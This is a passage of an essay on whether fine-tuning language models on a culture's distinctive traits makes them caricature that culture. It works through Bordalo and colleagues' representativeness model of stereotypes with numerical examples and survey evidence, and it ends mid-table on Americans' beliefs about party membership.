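# Does training on a culture's most distinctive traits teach language models to caricature it?

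## What counts as distinctive, typical and caricatured

Large language models learn from text that heavily overrepresents English and the wealthy West, so they tend to answer questions about marriage, religion or obedience to parents as people in Western countries would. Developers who want a model to serve users elsewhere often train it further on material about a particular culture, and some choose material for what sets that culture apart from others. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) argue in *Stereotypes* that people picture a group by the traits that distinguish it, and then overestimate how common those traits are. If data chosen for distinctiveness has the same effect on a model, training meant to reduce its Western bias will lead it to exaggerate how common a culture's distinctive traits are.

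The Western lean is well established. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) links it to training text that covers cultures unevenly. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from international value surveys to twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. All ten models that answered enough questions fell on the self-expression side, rather than the survival side, of a standard map of world values, in line with earlier findings of a Western lean. Their exact positions are less reliable, because in 49 of 117 pairings of model and question, random variation and rewording changed the answer more than the models differed from one another. Fluency in a language doesn't remove the lean. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, found no consistent link between how well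 a model handles Danish, Dutch or Portuguese and how well it reproduces the values of people who speak them.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) audited the advice that three commercial models gave users from ten countries on dilemmas such as an arranged marriage. On a five-point scale from collectivist to individualist, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers, and 1.85 points more for Nigeria. But the models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than Japanese people report being, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to old stereotypes in the training text. The sizes are rough, since two other language models scored the advice and agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575). Still, the direction of the Japanese result means that a model can misrepresent a culture by making it too foreign as well as too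 Western.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, is now the de facto remedy, according to *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026). Some methods, including the one in *CAReDiO* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025), collect cultural material and also score each example for distinctiveness.

### What a model learns from fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss, which is large whenever the model gave a low probability to what actually came next. Suppose the fine-tuning set contains the same survey question a hundred times, with answer A in 60 cases, B in 30 and C in 10. The average loss is then

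−(0.6 × log p(A) + 0.3 × log p(B) + 0.1 × log p(C)),

where p is the model's probability for each answer. This expression is smallest when the probabilities are exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pushing A higher helps on sixty examples and costs more on the other forty.

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) build on this property to train models to match the distribution of answers within American subgroups, such as people living in the South. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) applies the same kind of loss to whole countries. But a model learns the frequencies in its training set, so if whoever assembled the set changed the proportions, the loss pulls the model towards the changed ones. Suh and colleagues mention one common way this happens: recording only each group's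 most popular answer, which makes the target 100 per cent for that answer.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, appear to contradict this, claiming that this type of loss rewards the likelier answer and so erases minorities within a group. Under the formula above, an ideal learner would still give the minority's answer a probability of one tenth. But a chatbot that always returns its most probable answer will say A every time, even if its probabilities are perfect, and real fine-tuning is far from ideal. Preference training, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better, doesn't guarantee the right proportions even for an ideal learner, because the pairs need not carry any information about how many people hold each view.

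All this assumes that a culture has frequencies to learn. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) make the clearest case for this in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*. They treat a values survey roughly as a geneticist treats a genome. Each question is a location, each answer is a variant found there, and a culture is described by the share of people who give each answer. They argue that averages hide too much. Brazil and Turkey score 38 and 37 on a widely used index of individualism, yet beliefs vary considerably more among Brazilians than among Turks. Rystrøm and colleagues likewise define cultural alignment as reproducing a population's spread of opinion. For example, some Danes oppose abortion, but the subject divides Denmark much less than it divides the United States. A survey leaves out most of what people mean by culture, including manners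 and humour, but it provides a true frequency to check a model against.

### Distinctive traits and typical ones

The *prevalence* of a trait or answer is the share of a group that has that trait or gives that answer. In the example below, a target group, G, and a comparison group, not-G, answer the same question.

| Answer | Prevalence in G | Prevalence in not-G | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
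| A | 60% | 68% | 0.88 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| C | 10% | 2% | 5 |

A trait's *likelihood ratio* is its prevalence in G divided by its prevalence in not-G. A *distinctive trait* has a high ratio, and a *typical trait* is common in the group. Here A is the typical answer and C is by far the more distinctive one, although only one in ten members of G gives it. Someone who hears C therefore has good reason to guess that the speaker belongs to G, but no good reason to expect C from any given member of G.

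Psychologists call this ratio a trait's *representativeness*. The term can be confusing because Yao and colleagues use it for how central a trait is to a culture, which is closer to typicality.

Real cases are much like the invented one. About 10 per cent of Irish people have red hair, compared with less than 2 per cent of the world's population (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025, *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*). Florida is famous for its old people, but only about 17 per cent of its residents are over 65. These examples are not unusual. Bordalo and colleagues prove that when two different groups rank the possible answers in the same order of how common they are, the most distinctive answer is not the most common one for at least one of the groups. Countries are often that similar. Rystrøm and colleagues compared the share of people in favour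 of each of a long list of propositions, and most pairs of countries in their sample correlated at between 0.7 and 0.95. Distinctive and typical traits do coincide where groups differ greatly, as with blond hair in Sweden.

Two features of the ratio cause problems later. First, it depends on which groups are compared. Red hair distinguishes the Irish from other Europeans, but Bordalo and colleagues suggest that Catholicism is the more likely stereotype when the Irish are compared with Scots. Second, the ratio ignores how common a trait is. A trait found in 50 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another has a ratio of 5, and so does a trait found in 0.5 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

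### Measuring exaggeration

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, take their definition of caricature from the study of drawings. By their definition, a caricature singles its subject out from other people by exaggerating features the subject really has. A portrait that only differs from the average face doesn't qualify, and neither does a complete distortion. In survey answers, a *caricature* gives a group's distinctive traits more weight than their prevalence warrants. If 10 per cent of G answer C, a model that answers C on behalf of G 30 per cent of the time has caricatured G. A model that does so 10 per cent of the time shows *calibration*, meaning that it attributes the trait to the group as often as the group has it.

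The Japanese result above is a doubtful case under this definition. Japan was the most individualist of the ten countries on the survey items that Jeripity Venkata used, which covered topics such as divorce, religion and authority. Collectivist advice for Japanese users therefore doesn't exaggerate any difference that those items can detect. A stereotype has a *kernel of truth* only if it exaggerates a real difference in the right direction, and this one no longer seems to.

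For answers on a numerical scale, Bordalo and colleagues supply an equation that Jeoung and colleagues later applied to language models. Write g for the *exaggeration coefficient*:

estimated mean of G = (1 + g) × true mean of G − g × true mean of not-G.

Suppose the true means are 5 for G and 4 for not-G, and someone estimates the mean of G at 5.5. Then 5.5 = 5(1 + g) − 4g = 5 + g, so g = 0.5, which means the estimate is too high by half the true gap. A g of zero means the estimate is accurate, and a negative g means it understates the difference. At g = −1, the estimate for G equals the mean of not-G, as it would if a model answered for everyone as if they belonged to the comparison group.

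The coefficient also works for a single yes-or-no trait, because the mean is then the prevalence. If C has a prevalence of 10 per cent in G and 2 per cent in not-G, an estimate of 18 per cent for G gives g = 1. The coefficient is unstable when the true gap is small. An error of 0.1 on the scale gives g = 0.1 when the groups are a full point apart and g = 1 when they are a tenth of a point apart, so a large coefficient can result from a trivial error. It also doesn't measure how much the members of a group differ among themselves.

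### Two kinds of flattening

*Flattening* is a loss of variety in a model's answers, either within a group, when the model makes its members too much alike, or between groups, when it makes the groups too much alike. Flattening between groups is the opposite of caricature, but flattening within a group can occur with or without caricature. The cases below use the running example. The fourth column gives the chance that two random members of G disagree, and the fifth gives the share of answers that would have to change for the two groups to match.

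| What the model does | Answers for G (A/B/C, %) | Answers for not-G (A/B/C, %) | Two members of G disagree | Gap between groups | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the true shares | 60/30/10 | 68/30/2 | 54% | 8 points | Calibrated |
| Answers for everyone as not-G | 68/30/2 | 68/30/2 | 45% | 0 | Flattening between groups |
| Gives everyone the typical answer | 100/0/0 | 100/0/0 | 0% | 0 | Both kinds of flattening |
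| Triples the distinctive answer | 40/30/30 | 68/30/2 | 66% | 28 points | Caricature alone |
| Gives all of G the distinctive answer | 0/0/100 | 68/30/2 | 0% | 98 points | Caricature, with flattening within G |

The last row describes what people usually mean by a stereotype, such as the belief that all Irish people have red hair. Bordalo and colleagues note that their model of human judgement often produces this combination. When people recall only a group's most distinctive types, their estimate of the group's average becomes more extreme and their estimate of its spread shrinks. The third row is easy to confuse with the last. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) describes models that compress their answers to "one stereotype per group", but if the remaining answer is the group's most common one, the models haven't exaggerated a distinctive trait. Evidence that fine-tuned models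 lose variety therefore doesn't by itself show that they caricature.

High accuracy scores can hide a loss of variation within a group. Ziaei measures this flattening by dividing the standard deviation of a model's answers by that of people's answers, so 1 is ideal and 0 means every simulated person gives the same answer. A rule that always gives each country's most common answer scores 0 on this measure, yet it matches the individual respondent 63.2 per cent of the time, more often than any model in the study.

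Flattening between groups is harder to isolate. Zhang and colleagues score how differently a model answers for people from two different countries, and report scores below 11 for every fine-tuned model, compared with 37.9 for real respondents. That is a severe loss of variety, but the score mixes variety between groups with variety within them. In the running example, a random member of G and a random member of not-G disagree half the time, slightly less often than two members of G do, even though the groups differ. Most of such a score reflects disagreement between individuals, and it would fall if a model only made the answers within each country more uniform.

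### What a positive answer requires

Training on distinctive traits can teach caricature only if the selected data contain those traits more often than they occur in the group. This is likely where C is the most distinctive answer, and less likely if the selection also requires traits to be common in the group. The model must then learn the inflated frequency and use it when it answers for the group, which a small training set or a different training objective might prevent.

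The remaining condition is that the model ends up further from the real group than it was before. Suppose it began with the answers of not-G, giving C 2 per cent of the time (g = −1), and after fine-tuning gives C 15 per cent of the time, with A making up the difference. This is a caricature, since the true figure is 10 per cent, but it is also an improvement, because the error has fallen from eight points to five. The error is larger than it was at the start only if the model gives C more than 18 per cent of the time, where g passes 1. Measured by the fine-tuning loss function, the break-even point is higher, between 25 and 26 per cent, because that function heavily penalises nearly omitting a real minority. Testing this condition on an actual model requires the trait's real prevalence in the group and the model's rate before and after training.

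## How formal models turn a real difference into a stereotype

If 10 per cent of G give answer C, someone who knows G well should estimate about 10 per cent. Bordalo and colleagues set out to explain why people who have the right figure in memory would still guess higher. They started from the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed in 1972 that people often judge how probable something is by how *representative* it is. By 1983 the two were defining representativeness by the contrast with a reference class that the likelihood ratio measures. *The Rational Basis of Representativeness* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) repeats one of Kahneman and Tversky's examples, in which being divorced four times is more representative of a Hollywood actress than voting Democratic is, but less probable.

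Bordalo and colleagues apply the idea to groups. Someone estimating the distribution of hair colour among the Irish instead answers the easier question of which hair colour distinguishes them. Red-haired people come to mind at once, so the person overestimates how common red hair is. In this model, people have already learned the true distribution and the error comes from recall, so seeing more of the group wouldn't by itself correct it.

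### Weighting what comes to mind

The model has one central equation. For each answer t that members of G can give,

believed share of t = (true share of t × weight of t) ÷ (sum of true share × weight over all answers).

The division makes the believed shares add up to 100 per cent. The weights depend only on likelihood ratios. Raising one answer's ratio never lowers that answer's weight or raises another's. If G and not-G are identical, every ratio is 1, all the weights are equal and the believed shares match the true ones. Because the weight multiplies the true share, the believed share of a rare trait can be too high, but that of a trait nobody in the group has is always zero.

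Bordalo and colleagues offer several versions of the weight. Under *truncation*, people recall only the answers with the highest likelihood ratios, in their true proportions to one another. A developer who keeps only the most distinctive training examples does something similar. Under *rank-based discounting*, people recall every answer, but each step down the ranking multiplies an answer's weight by a constant δ (delta) between 0 and 1. The smooth version uses the likelihood ratio raised to a power θ (theta) as the weight. Beliefs are accurate at θ = 0 and become more distorted as θ rises.

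In the running example, G's true shares for A, B and C are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and the likelihood ratios are 0.88, 1 and 5. With θ = 1, multiplying each share by its ratio gives 52.9, 30 and 50. Dividing each of these by their total, 132.9, gives the believed shares in the third row below.

| Weighting rule | A | B | C | Two members of G disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true shares) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 54% |
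| Smooth, θ = 0.5 | 51.8% | 27.6% | 20.6% | 61% |
| Smooth, θ = 1 | 39.8% | 22.6% | 37.6% | 65% |
| Smooth, θ = 2 | 14.3% | 9.2% | 76.5% | 39% |
| Rank-based, δ = 0.5 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% | 66% |
| Truncation to two answers | 0% | 75% | 25% | 38% |
| Truncation to one answer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Every rule at least doubles the share of C, but many of their other results differ. Truncation to two answers makes B the view of three quarters of G, although B is equally common in both groups. Truncation also depends only on the ranking, not on the size of the real difference. Suppose 2.1 per cent of G and 2 per cent of not-G held C, with A making up the difference. Truncation to one answer would still attribute C to everyone in G, while the smooth rule with θ = 1 would put it at 2.2 per cent.

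The rules also disagree on whether a stereotype makes a group's members look alike. With θ = 1, people think G is more divided than it is, while under truncation to one answer they think it is unanimous. The usual complaint that stereotypes erase variety within a group therefore fits truncation better than mild overweighting, although a large enough θ also erases variety.

Bordalo and colleagues prove that when two groups are nearly alike, any smooth rule reduces approximately to the equation that defines the exaggeration coefficient, g, and for the power rule g equals θ. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, g equals θ exactly, and people judge the spread correctly, which they wouldn't under truncation. But g is not the same for every trait. In the running example, θ = 1 gives C a g of about 3.5, because its likelihood ratio of 5 is far from 1. An average coefficient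 can therefore hide much larger errors about rare, highly distinctive traits.

### Elderly Floridians and red-haired Irish people

Florida's reputation for old people rests on a small difference. In a 2014 draft of their paper, Bordalo and colleagues reported that people aged 65 and over made up 18.2 per cent of Florida's population (17 per cent in the published version) and 13.7 per cent of the country's, a ratio of 1.33. Adults under 65 were by far the largest group in both places, at 61.1 per cent in Florida and 62.8 per cent nationally, but their ratio was just below 1, and children had the lowest ratio. Truncation to the one group with the highest ratio therefore produces a stereotype in which every Floridian is elderly.

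The smooth rule exaggerates much less. With θ = 1, it raises the elderly share of Floridians from 18 to only 24 per cent, and θ would have to be about 4.5 before half of them seemed elderly. So the popular image of Florida requires either severe forgetting or some further cause, such as how often people hear about its retirees. The rule exaggerates red hair among the Irish more, because it is rare elsewhere. If 10 per cent of Irish people and 2 per cent of everyone else have it, θ = 1 produces an estimate of 38 per cent for the Irish. Bordalo and colleagues use both examples to illustrate the model and don't report what people actually estimate in either case. They tested the model with experiments and an analysis of political surveys.

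### Results that hold under any weighting rule

When two similar groups share the same most common trait, it can't be the stereotype of both. A trait's likelihood ratio for not-G is the inverse of its ratio for G, so the most distinctive trait of one group is the least distinctive of the other. In the running example, A is the most common answer in both groups and the most distinctive answer of not-G, so not-G gets a fairly sensible stereotype, while G gets C. Using the difference in percentage points instead of the ratio wouldn't help, because the difference changes sign between the two groups.

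Bordalo and colleagues find the same asymmetry in a 2012 Gallup poll on human origins. Creationism was both the most common and the most distinctive belief among Republicans. 58 per cent of them held it, compared with 41 per cent of Democrats. The most distinctive belief among Democrats was that humans evolved without God's involvement, which 19 per cent of them accepted, compared with 5 per cent of Republicans. Someone who pictures Democrats as holding this view is therefore picturing a belief less than half as common among them as creationism. Bordalo and colleagues also discuss Americans' association of Europeans with holidays. By their figures, Europeans work 47 weeks a year and Americans 49, so holidays distinguish Europeans but take up only about a tenth of their year.

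The problem disappears when the order of traits from most to least common in one group is reversed in the other, though people will still overstate how many members fit the stereotype.

When answers fall on a scale and the likelihood ratio rises steadily from one end to the other, people in the model overestimate the mean of the higher group and underestimate the mean of the lower one. They exaggerate a difference that is real, the stereotype's "kernel of truth". If A, B and C are scores of 1, 2 and 3, the true means are 1.50 for G and 1.34 for not-G. With θ = 1, the believed means are 1.98 and 1.29, so the gap grows from 0.16 to 0.69. Nearly all of the change is in G, because C is already so rare in not-G that underestimating it barely lowers the mean.

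Two groups can also have the same average but differ in variety. Suppose G's answers on the three-point scale are 20, 60 and 20 per cent, and those of not-G are 10, 80 and 10. Both means are 2. Both extremes are distinctive of G, so with θ = 1 people would believe its answers to be 32, 36 and 32 per cent, and those of not-G to be about 4, 91 and 4. They get both averages right but overestimate how polarised G is and how uniform not-G is. Bordalo and colleagues point out that this contradicts the common view that stereotypes always make a group seem less varied. The same effect could well occur with national cultures. Muthukrishna and colleagues found more varied beliefs among Brazilians than among Turks, and if the extra variety lies at both extremes, someone comparing the two countries should exaggerate Brazil's diversity and Turkey's uniformity.

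### Why the comparison group matters

Because the weights come from ratios, a group's stereotype can change while the group itself stays the same. Suppose people compare G with a group whose answers are 30 per cent A, 60 per cent B and 10 per cent C. The ratios for G are now 2, 0.5 and 1. With θ = 1, the believed shares are 83 per cent for A, 10 for B and 7 for C. The believed share of C was 38 per cent under the original comparison and is now slightly below the true share.

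The same reasoning explains why Irish people might be stereotyped as redheads when compared with other Europeans, but as Catholics when compared with Scots. Bordalo and colleagues describe each person by hair colour and religion, and assume for simplicity that the two are unrelated within each country. The share of red-haired Catholics is then the share of redheads multiplied by the share of Catholics. They also assume that Catholics are as common in Ireland as in the rest of Europe, so religion cancels out when the Irish share is divided by the European share, leaving only hair colour. Red hair is about as common among Scots as among the Irish, so hair colour cancels out of that comparison, leaving religion.

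This makes the model hard to apply where the comparison isn't obvious. A question about Republicans implies a comparison with Democrats, but a question about Nigerians might imply one with Ghanaians, Americans or the whole world, and each could produce a different stereotype. When the context doesn't imply a comparison group, Bordalo and colleagues use the rest of the relevant population. They also take the list of possible traits as given. This matters under truncation, because splitting one answer into several changes which answers count as top-ranked. The smooth rule is less sensitive to how the traits are listed.

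Because stereotypes depend on comparisons between groups, news that applies equally to both groups leaves the most distinctive trait in place, as Bordalo and colleagues show in their 2014 draft. A nationwide fall in crime, for instance, doesn't improve the reputation of a group that still accounts for most of the criminals. Under truncation, people also overreact to a new example of a rare trait they already associate with the group, and ignore examples of traits they have forgotten. But once the difference between two groups reverses, the stereotype should reverse too, even if the change was small. That prediction fits poorly with the collectivist advice that Jeripity Venkata found language models giving to Japanese users. If that advice reflects an outdated belief, representativeness based on current frequencies can't account for it.

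### Not a confusion of two probabilities

Confusing the probability that an Irish person has red hair with the probability that a red-haired person is Irish would make people underestimate how common red hair is among the Irish. People do confuse such pairs, but that doesn't explain the stereotype here. If one person in a thousand is Irish, the red hair figures used above imply that only about 0.5 per cent of red-haired people are Irish. Anyone who gave that figure as the share of Irish people with red hair would be underestimating it twentyfold. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because it compares prevalence within each group, so the size of the groups doesn't affect it.

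The model also predicts that people will overestimate the average age of Floridians. A question about average age has no reversed version for them to confuse it with.

Bordalo and colleagues claim to explain *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to forget how rare something is when new evidence points to it. In their example, 5 per cent of people have a disease, and a test detects 90 per cent of cases but also flags 5 per cent of healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 49 per cent chance of being ill. In the model, people who test positive are the group, those who test negative are the comparison group, and being ill is the distinctive trait of the first. With θ = 1, the estimate rises to 99 per cent. Models of this error more usually give the base rate too little weight in the calculation, which has the strange consequence that a person could become less confident of being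 healthy after a negative test. In Bordalo and colleagues' model, beliefs always move in the direction of the evidence, but too far. The researchers know of no experiment that settles which description is right.

### Rival explanations

Other theories of stereotyping make different predictions, most clearly when the comparison group changes or when there is no real difference to exaggerate.

| Account | What produces the belief | Estimate of C in G (true share 10%) | If the comparison group changes | If the groups don't differ |
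|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Distinctive traits come to mind first | Too high | The estimate changes | Accurate beliefs |
| Statistical discrimination | People know the true shares | 10% | No change | Accurate beliefs |
| Recall by commonness | Common traits come to mind first | Too low | No change | The same simplified picture of both |
| Availability | Recent or repeated examples come to mind first | Depends on exposure | No change | A false difference, if exposure differs |
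| Prejudice | Hostility or self-interest | Too high if C is discreditable | No change needed | A false difference |
| Biased sampling | People meet too few members of some groups | Depends on whom they meet | No change needed | A false difference |

The standard account in economics is *statistical discrimination*, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed in the early 1970s. An employer who can't observe an applicant's ability relies on the average ability of the applicant's group. This may be unfair to the applicant, but the employer is right about the group. Statistical discrimination corresponds to θ = 0 in the smooth model. Bordalo and colleagues object that this theory doesn't account for plainly inaccurate stereotypes, like those of Florida and Ireland.

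Some later economic models assume that people simplify their beliefs by keeping what is common. In the running example, people would remember only A, which flattens the group without caricaturing it. People rely on a few examples in both theories, which differ only in whether people underestimate the rare, distinctive answer C, as they do here, or overestimate it.

Clark McCauley and Christopher Stitt had already used ratios to measure stereotypes in 1978. They asked people what percentage of Germans were industrious, and what percentage of all the world's people were, and divided the first answer by the second. A *diagnostic ratio* above 1 marked the trait as part of the stereotype. For a group as small as one nation, this is almost the same as the likelihood ratio, except that McCauley and Stitt calculated it from people's beliefs rather than from facts. They also found that people's estimates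 closely matched what Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, implied from their other answers. But someone who believes that 38 per cent of G give answer C can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. The diagnostic ratio therefore measures which traits people consider distinctive, but not whether they exaggerate them.

Tenenbaum and Griffiths go further and argue that judgements of representativeness are rational. They define representativeness as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In Bayes' rule this is exactly the amount by which an observation should shift a person's belief:

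log of the new odds = log of the likelihood ratio + log of the old odds.

If a stranger is equally likely to come from G or not-G, hearing answer C raises the odds of G from even to 5 to 1. On this view, people who call C a good example of what G thinks are correctly reporting how strongly C indicates G. Tenenbaum and Griffiths asked 278 students how well various runs of coin flips represented a fair coin, a biased coin and other processes. Their measure of evidence correlated with the ratings at 0.94, compared with 0.92 for a measure of similarity and 0.87 for the probability of each run. It did only slightly better than similarity, but another of their surveys is harder to explain by adding up how representative each example is. Students thought three robins were less representative of birds than a robin, an eagle and a seagull, even though others had rated the robin as the most representative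 bird when each was judged alone.

The two theories use the same ratio but differ on what people do with it. Tenenbaum and Griffiths explain what people consider a good example, but don't claim that people misjudge how common it is. Someone could think red hair is very Irish while knowing that only a tenth of Irish people have it. To show that people exaggerate, researchers therefore need to ask them how common the traits are, not just which traits are characteristic of the group.

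### Availability

Kahneman and Tversky also studied *availability*, the ease with which examples come to mind because they are frequent, recent or often repeated. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that Americans thinking about Arabs soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001 might have recalled terrorists more readily than Bedouins, although Bedouins are far more numerous and, since all of them are Arabs, more representative. Repetition in the news can make one type of person come to mind first even when another is both more common and more distinctive of the group.

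An extension of the model lets commonness compete with distinctiveness. In it, Bordalo and colleagues measure how easily a trait comes to mind as

prevalence in G ÷ (prevalence in not-G + k),

where k is zero or more. At k = 0 this is the likelihood ratio. As k grows, the comparison group matters less and the ranking approaches the order of how common the traits are in G. In the running example, with prevalences written as fractions, C comes to mind most easily until k reaches 0.112, and A after that. A moderate k also explains why someone asked for a typical Democrat's job might think of a professor but not of a professor of comparative literature, who is probably more distinctive but much rarer. The extension could stand in for availability if people count each repeated news story as a new observation, although Bordalo and colleagues call this a crude measure.

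Representativeness and availability can both inflate estimates of a distinctive trait, so we can't tell from an overestimate alone which mechanism is at work. We can distinguish them by changing the comparison group while keeping exposure to the target group constant. Representativeness predicts that the estimate will change, which availability alone does not.

### Stereotypes without a kernel of truth

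Prejudice can't be the only cause of stereotypes. Many social scientists have argued that people hold derogatory beliefs about a group because they dislike it or benefit from its low standing, largely regardless of the facts. Bordalo and colleagues accept that this may be right in some important cases but think it leaves out too much. Some stereotypes are flattering, such as the belief that Asians are good at mathematics, and others are roughly accurate, such as the belief that the Dutch are tall. Stereotypes also change. Americans saw Jews as religious and uneducated at the start of the twentieth century and as high achievers at the start of the twenty-first. Prejudice may still contribute to other stereotypes, and the model allows for this, because something has to determine which traits people consider and which groups they compare.

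A well-known experiment creates more difficulty for the model of Bordalo and colleagues, because it produced a stereotype even though the groups behaved equally well. *Attentional Processes in Stereotype Formation* (Sherman, Kruschke and colleagues, 2009) describes how David Hamilton and Robert Gifford told participants in 1976 about 18 good and 8 bad acts by members of a large group, and 9 good and 4 bad acts by members of a small one. Good acts made up 69 per cent of the total for each group, so all the likelihood ratios were 1 and the model predicts accurate beliefs. Participants nevertheless thought better of the large group, and people in such experiments often overestimate the number of bad acts by the small one.

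Sherman and colleagues attribute this to the order in which people learn. People learn about the larger group first and associate it with good behaviour, which is the most common kind. To tell the smaller group apart, they then attend to whatever doesn't fit that first impression, which is the bad behaviour. The same process exaggerates real differences, and five experiments by Sherman and colleagues supported it as an explanation for both effects. One alternative, proposed by Klaus Fiedler, is that people remember the smaller group less well, so their estimates for it drift further towards an even split between good and bad. Sherman and colleagues think the effect has several causes. But their theory, unlike Fiedler's, predicts that people will define the group they learn about second by how it differs from the first.

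False differences can also arise without any failure of memory or attention. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) simulated people choosing which of four groups to ask for help. Members of every group helped 90 per cent of the time. Each simulated person began by expecting help half the time from each group and updated that estimate correctly after every encounter. One success raised the estimate for a group to 67 per cent, and a second raised it to 75. Since that group now looked best, the person usually went back to it and learned little about the others, whose estimates stayed too low. After 40 rounds, the simulated people typically favoured one group only because of early luck. Two online experiments with a total of 2,404 adults reproduced the pattern.

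In the theory of Bai and colleagues, enough evidence about every group would largely correct the mistake. When they made the simulated person choose groups at random, the estimates were much closer to the truth, because the person then saw enough evidence about all four groups. But in the recall model of Bordalo and colleagues, people exaggerate even with complete information about both groups.

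## Whether people exaggerate group differences in experiments and surveys

Bordalo and colleagues tested whether people exaggerate group differences even after seeing every member of both groups. They showed 301 people drawings of 25 girls and 25 boys in coloured T-shirts. In both conditions, 13 girls wore purple and 12 wore green. The boys wore the same mix in the control condition, but in the other condition they wore blue instead of green, so only girls had green shirts. Participants looked for 15 seconds, long enough to notice how the groups differed but not to memorise the numbers. After a few unrelated questions, they earned money for accurate answers about the shirts. The colours swapped roles between participants, so the result didn't depend on anything special about green.

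Each group had one more purple shirt than shirts of its other colour. In the control condition, 35 per cent of participants wrongly named the less common colour as a group's most common one. This rose to 46 per cent when only one group wore the less common colour. On average, participants in the control condition remembered 0.54 more purple shirts than shirts of the other colour, while those in the other condition remembered 0.72 fewer.

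Since the girls' shirts never changed, the change in the boys' shirts must have caused the difference. Simple exposure would have had the opposite effect, because people in the control condition saw 24 green shirts and the others saw only 12. But the bias was small. If each person's figures for a group added up to 25, the average estimate of the share of girls wearing the less common colour was about 49 per cent in the control condition and 51 per cent in the other, when the true share was 48. No boy wore green in the other condition, so green's likelihood ratio was infinite, and under the smooth rule any θ above zero would mean that people remembered every girl in green. The rank-based rule fits if δ is about 0.87, which is a much milder exaggeration than the δ of 0.5 in the earlier table.

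Bordalo and colleagues refined this design over several attempts. Across all the similar designs, with 741 participants, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to name the less common type when it was distinctive. The effect was in the predicted direction in five of six samples. In another set of designs, 402 people judged which of two groups had the higher average. The effect was in the predicted direction in only three of five samples, and the combined effect was just short of statistical significance.

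Later experiments by largely the same team found a bigger effect. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2019), in *Memory and Representativeness*, showed people 15 blue numbers and 10 orange ones, mixed with 25 other images. When the other images were grey shapes, 65 per cent of people correctly said that a number picked at random was probably blue, but only 45 per cent did when the other images were blue words. The researchers explain this by *interference*, in which memories of blue words make it harder to recall blue numbers, so orange numbers come to mind more easily.

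In a further experiment everyone saw the same images: 15 small blue numbers, 10 large orange numbers and 25 large blue words. Asked about colour, 40 per cent of people thought a random number was more likely to be orange than blue, but asked about size, only 17 per cent thought it was more likely to be large than small, although the large numbers were the orange ones. The question came after the images, so its wording must have changed what people recalled.

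In *Seeing What Is Representative*, Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2023) found a related bias in how people judge individuals. Participants saw new evidence about a person as more representative of that person's group than it was. The bias disappeared when participants couldn't contrast the groups.

### Beliefs about liberals and conservatives

Bordalo and colleagues reanalysed two American surveys to see whether people make the same error about real groups. In the first, 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives answered 45 moral questions on a six-point scale, sometimes for themselves and sometimes as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would. The second, the American National Election Survey, asked more than 20,000 people between 1964 and 2012 for their own positions on political issues and for those of the two parties. Ten of its issues used a seven-point scale. With each issue in each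 year counted separately, the surveys allow 111 comparisons. People overestimated the gap between the two sides in 109 of them, by an average of 0.62 points.

The election survey may overstate the exaggeration because it asked people to place the parties, and party politicians may really be further apart than their voters. But the moral survey asked about typical liberals and conservatives, and people exaggerated slightly more there (0.66 points, compared with 0.59).

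Statistical discrimination can't explain these errors, because it assumes accurate beliefs. It's harder to rule out that people recall a group's most common answers, because these are often its most distinctive ones too. For example, "strongly disagree" was both the most common and the most distinctive conservative response to the statement that killing a human being can never be right, and people misjudged the conservative average by only 0.09 points. But when the question was how much it matters morally whether someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person, the most distinctive conservative answers were that it matters slightly or not at all. Neither was the most common answer, and people misjudged the conservative average by 1.06 points.

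The same pattern holds across the surveys. The higher the ratio of conservatives to liberals at the conservative end of the scale, the more people exaggerated the difference between the two sides, though the effect on beliefs about liberals was weak in the election survey. The pattern remained when Bordalo and colleagues controlled for how common those answers were. They also compared versions of truncation. The version that best fitted people's beliefs assumed that they kept the four or five most distinctive positions out of six or seven and forgot the rest. It fitted better than assuming that people kept the most common positions or had accurate beliefs. So people seem to neglect the least distinctive answers, which is a much milder error than picturing only the most distinctive one.

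The equation that defines g fits less well. As it predicts, people placed conservatives further to the right on issues where liberals stood further to the left. But the equation also gives a group's own true average a weight of 1 + g, which should be more than 1. The combined estimates of this weight were 0.96 for conservatives and 0.73 for liberals, possibly because people also have a fixed idea of where each side stands, whatever the issue.

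### What Americans think the parties are made of

Ahler and Sood (2017), in *The Parties in our Heads*, found much larger errors. In March 2015 they asked 1,000 Americans what percentage of each party's supporters belonged to four groups that people associate with that party.

| Party | Group | True share | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Black | 23.9% | 41.9% |
| Democrats | Union members | 10.5% | 39.3% |
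| Democrats | Atheist or agnostic | 8.7% | 28.7% |
| Democrats | Gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6.3% | 31.7% |
| Republicans | Southern | 35.7% | 40.4% |
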